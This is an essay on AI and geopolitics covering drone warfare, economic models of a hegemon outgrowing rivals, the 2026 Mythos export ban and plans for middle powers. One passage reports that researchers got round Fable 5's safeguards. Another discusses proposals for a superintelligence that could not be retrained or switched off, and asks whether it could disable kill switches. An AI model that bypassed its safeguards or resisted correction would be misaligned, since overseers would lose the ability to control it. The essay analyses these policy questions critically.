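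Safer technology was only one reason for the increase in strikes. Al-Qaeda's allies had also spread to new countries, and Obama was trying to bring ground troops home, so some strikes probably replaced larger operations that would have killed more people. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 52 per cent of Americans approved of the strikes, but opponents outnumbered supporters in 39 of the 44 countries surveyed.

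Low risk to Americans also weakened a legal check. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president generally has to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya, which included drone strikes, did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces were in little danger. The House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the campaign, but on the same day it rejected a bill to restrict the funding, and the bombing went on until October. A president could make the same argument about a war fought entirely by machines, no matter how many foreigners it killed.

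Survey experiments suggest the same. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support using force when drones would replace ground troops. Michael Horowitz reported in 2016 that the American public became much more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect American forces. In a 2024 study by Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues, people's opposition to such weapons depended heavily on whether they thought the weapons made more mistakes than humans do. Opposition may therefore fade as the technology improves. These experiments can't show how voters would react to years of automated war, which no democracy has yet fought.

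#### How machines could also protect foreigners

Erik Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) makes a more hopeful argument. He agrees that drones lead governments to use force more often, but finds that drone operations are less likely to escalate, because losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump called off a retaliatory attack at the last minute, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate when the aircraft had carried no crew. In January 2024 a militia's drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States responded by hitting more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Both cases fit his argument, though they involved different presidents and different attackers.

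Machines might also fight more carefully. A drone could fly lower than NATO's pilots did over Serbia and take longer to identify a target. But soldiers sometimes carry out an order slowly when they dislike it, as the first crew that Athens sent to Mytilene did. An autonomous ship would probably have arrived too early for anyone to stop the massacre.

Congress's votes in 2026 roughly fit the argument that legislators are more likely to oppose a war when it hurts their own citizens. Congress narrowly rejected limits on force in Venezuela, where no Americans had died, but voted against the Iran war, which was killing Americans and raising fuel prices. The Iran war also lasted much longer, which may partly explain the different votes. Fuel prices would have risen even if machines had done all the fighting, because the world economy still depended on the Strait of Hormuz.

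### When a hegemon stops needing other countries

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leading country in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone. If all countries grow at the same percentage rate, a country with twice its neighbour's output will still have twice as much a century later. But if AI systems and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn output directly into more workers, who produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones.

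In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so its output at time t is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose the leader starts with 60 per cent of world output and grows by 5 per cent a year at first. If the rest of the world grows as one economy with the same k, it starts out growing by about 3.3 per cent a year.

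| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 19.8 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

These starting figures are illustrative, and the formula cannot hold for long because it implies infinite output in year 20. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. Even if it does, Forethought thinks a country could outgrow the rest only under demanding conditions.

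To outgrow the rest of the world, the leading country would need more than half of world output. If it had less, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

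The leader would also have to do without essential foreign goods for a while. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that make them. A sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Forethought still thinks a leader might accept that loss if its economy were doubling every year or faster, because it would soon recover.

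The hardest condition to meet is stopping other countries from copying the technology. Customers can train their own models on an AI's answers, and engineers can take a robot apart. American companies would also want to sell their AI to German factories, which already have the machines and workers, and the new robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales by American companies. Forethought expects such an effort mainly from a small group that had seized power, or from an American-led bloc trying to leave autocracies behind. A democracy that kept its open markets would therefore be more likely to stay dependent on other countries, which would be good for the people in them.

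Allies inside such a bloc would have reason to worry, because if 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology might prevent this. A leader could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the energy and materials in the solar system before anyone else could reach them.

#### How early others would have to act

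In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated thousands of 20-year races between a leading bloc and a follower. Each bloc's technology, use of AI and stock of hardware affected one another. The follower could eventually catch up in about 20 per cent of the runs. The leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower in 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In the rest, the gap was on course to keep widening, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

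These percentages are not forecasts. The key number in Sytsma's simulations determines whether a technological lead reinforces itself. Sytsma drew it evenly from a range, and the lead reinforces itself at about five-eighths of the values in that range. The simulations also leave out alliances and most ways governments might respond.

The results on timing are more useful. Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and let the follower act once the leader was five times richer. The follower could attack the leader's whole supply chain, for instance by restricting chips and equipment, or try to limit where the leader's AI was used.

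| Follower's response at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap avoided if AI speeds up its own improvement | Avoided if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate attack on the supply chain | 6% | 68% |
| Strong attack on the supply chain | 12% | 93% |
| Strong limits on where the AI is used | 1% | 19% |

The last column is based on only about 80 runs, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast. Countries that supply chips can restrain a leader whose advantage comes from building more hardware. If AI is rapidly improving itself, they have to act much earlier, and even a strong response made while the gap was still small worked only about a quarter of the time.

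Sytsma stresses that economic dominance is not the same as the power to coerce. A hegemon could gain the power to coerce before it became economically dominant, while it still bought its chips in Taiwan. It would then need Taiwanese factories but might threaten their owners instead of bargaining with them. Force has limits because it can easily wreck a chip factory, and even an intact one is hard to run without its engineers. These limits would protect the owners until robots could replace the engineers.

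### Who obtained Mythos, and who decided

In 2026 allied governments discovered how much they already depended on American decisions. In April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability made it too dangerous for general release. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says the company gave access to 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 organisations that it did not name. The American government also had access. *Cut Off* (Leicht, 2026) describes people in allied capitals reading the list of partners and finding only American companies. By June access had reportedly spread to about 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to *US Imposes Unprecedented AI Export Ban*.

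Until June, Anthropic chose who could use its model. On 12 June, days after it released the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and this bypass could have helped people carry out cyberattacks.

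Americans also lost access, but some of them got it back first. In late June the government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The same week, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic then added safeguards and released Fable 5 again on 1 July, while Mythos 5 returned only for approved government bodies and members of Anthropic's security programme. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* adds that Anthropic offered the American government more early access to its models. Allied governments seem to have had little influence on the outcome.

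America's allies complained loudly about the order, which treated countries with American defence treaties the same as all others. President Emmanuel Macron of France called the American reaction "strictly nationalist", according to the Grenada Chronicle. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models, Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists demands for European independence in AI from politicians as different as the French centrist Gabriel Attal and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders.

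In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis argues that the order may have been a legitimate security measure or a clumsy one, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. He is probably right about the motive, since the order also hurt an American company and its American customers. But a hospital or a bank that loses its defences overnight has the same problem whatever the motive was. The episode also showed every allied government that Washington could do this again within a day.

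#### How outsiders could reduce their dependence

Leicht expects access to AI to become scarcer. Governments fear misuse, companies fear that rivals will copy their models, and each new customer uses computing power that is already in short supply. Software companies used to welcome foreign customers because another copy cost almost nothing. An AI company with too few chips has less reason to care about losing foreign customers, who therefore have less leverage than you would expect from their numbers.

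ORF Middle East considers Chinese models that anyone can download good enough for most business uses, at a fraction of the price. No foreign government can switch off a model that already runs on a country's own computers. Such a model helps a hospital that wants a cheap assistant more than a bank whose attackers have the best model available.

Leicht suggests that allies offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. If a company broke the deal, the host country could cut off the electricity and leave it with an expensive, useless building. The deal is enforceable as long as computing power is scarce and the company needs that building. Leicht also wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models, which would cost about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed. These would be a more durable alternative, if the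 allies could keep up.

### A plan for the middle powers

The AI researcher Tom Davidson proposed a broader plan in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* (2026). The plan is mainly for democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which he expects to fall far behind the United States by default. They would help the United States stay ahead of China, and in exchange their companies and armed forces would get access to American AI on roughly equal terms. If the United States refused, they would threaten to sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead.

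Davidson recognises that the United States might keep the bargain only until it had superintelligence. He suggests that allies eventually demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States cut the allies off.

These threats would be strongest before the lead was won. Withholding chips hurts a country that needs more of them, and turning to China helps only while China is a serious competitor. A kill switch could last longer, but the allies would have to be sure that a superintelligence could not find and disable it, and be willing to use it against a country that could retaliate with overwhelming force. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a simpler strategy, the "Vassal's Wager", of backing one superpower and hoping that it wins. Even if that superpower wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a devastating war, the vassal can only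 hope for good treatment.

#### A superintelligence that refuses to attack

The second part of Davidson's plan is meant to work even if the allies lose their leverage. While they still had it, they would use it to make the United States build a superintelligence that refused to help attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson thinks the United States might accept, because it could still become as rich as it liked and has no great wish to conquer Britain or Japan.

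Davidson also gives the most serious objection, that the plan would need "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI". The promise would bind only if the United States could not break it by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, changing the law or bombing the data centres. In effect, Americans would have permanently given up political and military power to the AI. To check this, allies would need to know whether humans and other AIs could ever overpower it, which they could not learn by inspecting how engineers had trained it. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

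An irrevocable handover would also weaken Aschenbrenner's argument from error correction. If the AI misunderstood what counted as interference and refused to stop a foreign laboratory from making a dangerous virus, American voters could not correct it. But if voters kept the power to correct it, a president could use the same power to remove the protection.

Davidson suggests a promise lasting only two years, long enough to cover a burst of very fast improvement in AI software. After that, he expects allied control over chip supplies to matter more again. This is a more realistic request, though it depends on chips still being scarce when the two years end. Even if the United States could break the promise, doing so might give some warning. A president who had to retrain the military's AI before attacking Denmark would need engineers' help, and one of them might talk to a reporter.

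The plan does less for countries with little to bargain with. Nigeria and Bangladesh do not make chip equipment, so they could not demand a clause of their own. They would gain more from another of Davidson's suggestions, that powerful military AI should obey international law, because that law protects them too. He also admits that keeping more countries powerful could make wars more likely, encourage reckless competition in AI and make biological weapons harder to control.

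### A share of the votes

Forethought's proposal for a joint AI project would give member democracies a formal say in what the AI does. The project's board would decide which instructions the AI must follow, so a country with votes on the board could object before the AI acted. The votes would be weighted because, if every country had an equal vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Each country's share of the votes would also be fixed, so that no country could gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

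Forethought cites Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a precedent for an interim agreement that members renegotiate later. The precedent is encouraging because the United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member at 40 per cent. But the United States needed other countries to run the system, because an international phone call requires a ground station at the other end. A country with a decisive AI lead might not need other countries when the time came to renegotiate.

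Votes also give the other members little power if one member controls the data centres. Suppose the United States had 40 per cent of the votes but all the data centres were in Texas. The other members could outvote it, but it could ignore the result. To enforce their votes, they would need some physical control, such as data centres on their own territory or encryption that kept the AI from running without several members' keys. They would have to obtain this control at the start, and it would protect them only if the United States could not quickly build a second system without them.

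Countries outside the project could end up worse off. Forethought notes that they might otherwise threaten to withhold essential chip components, and that such threats would be less effective against a coalition containing the whole supply chain. Japan and the Netherlands would have traded their leverage for votes of their own, leaving a country like Brazil with nobody to bargain alongside.
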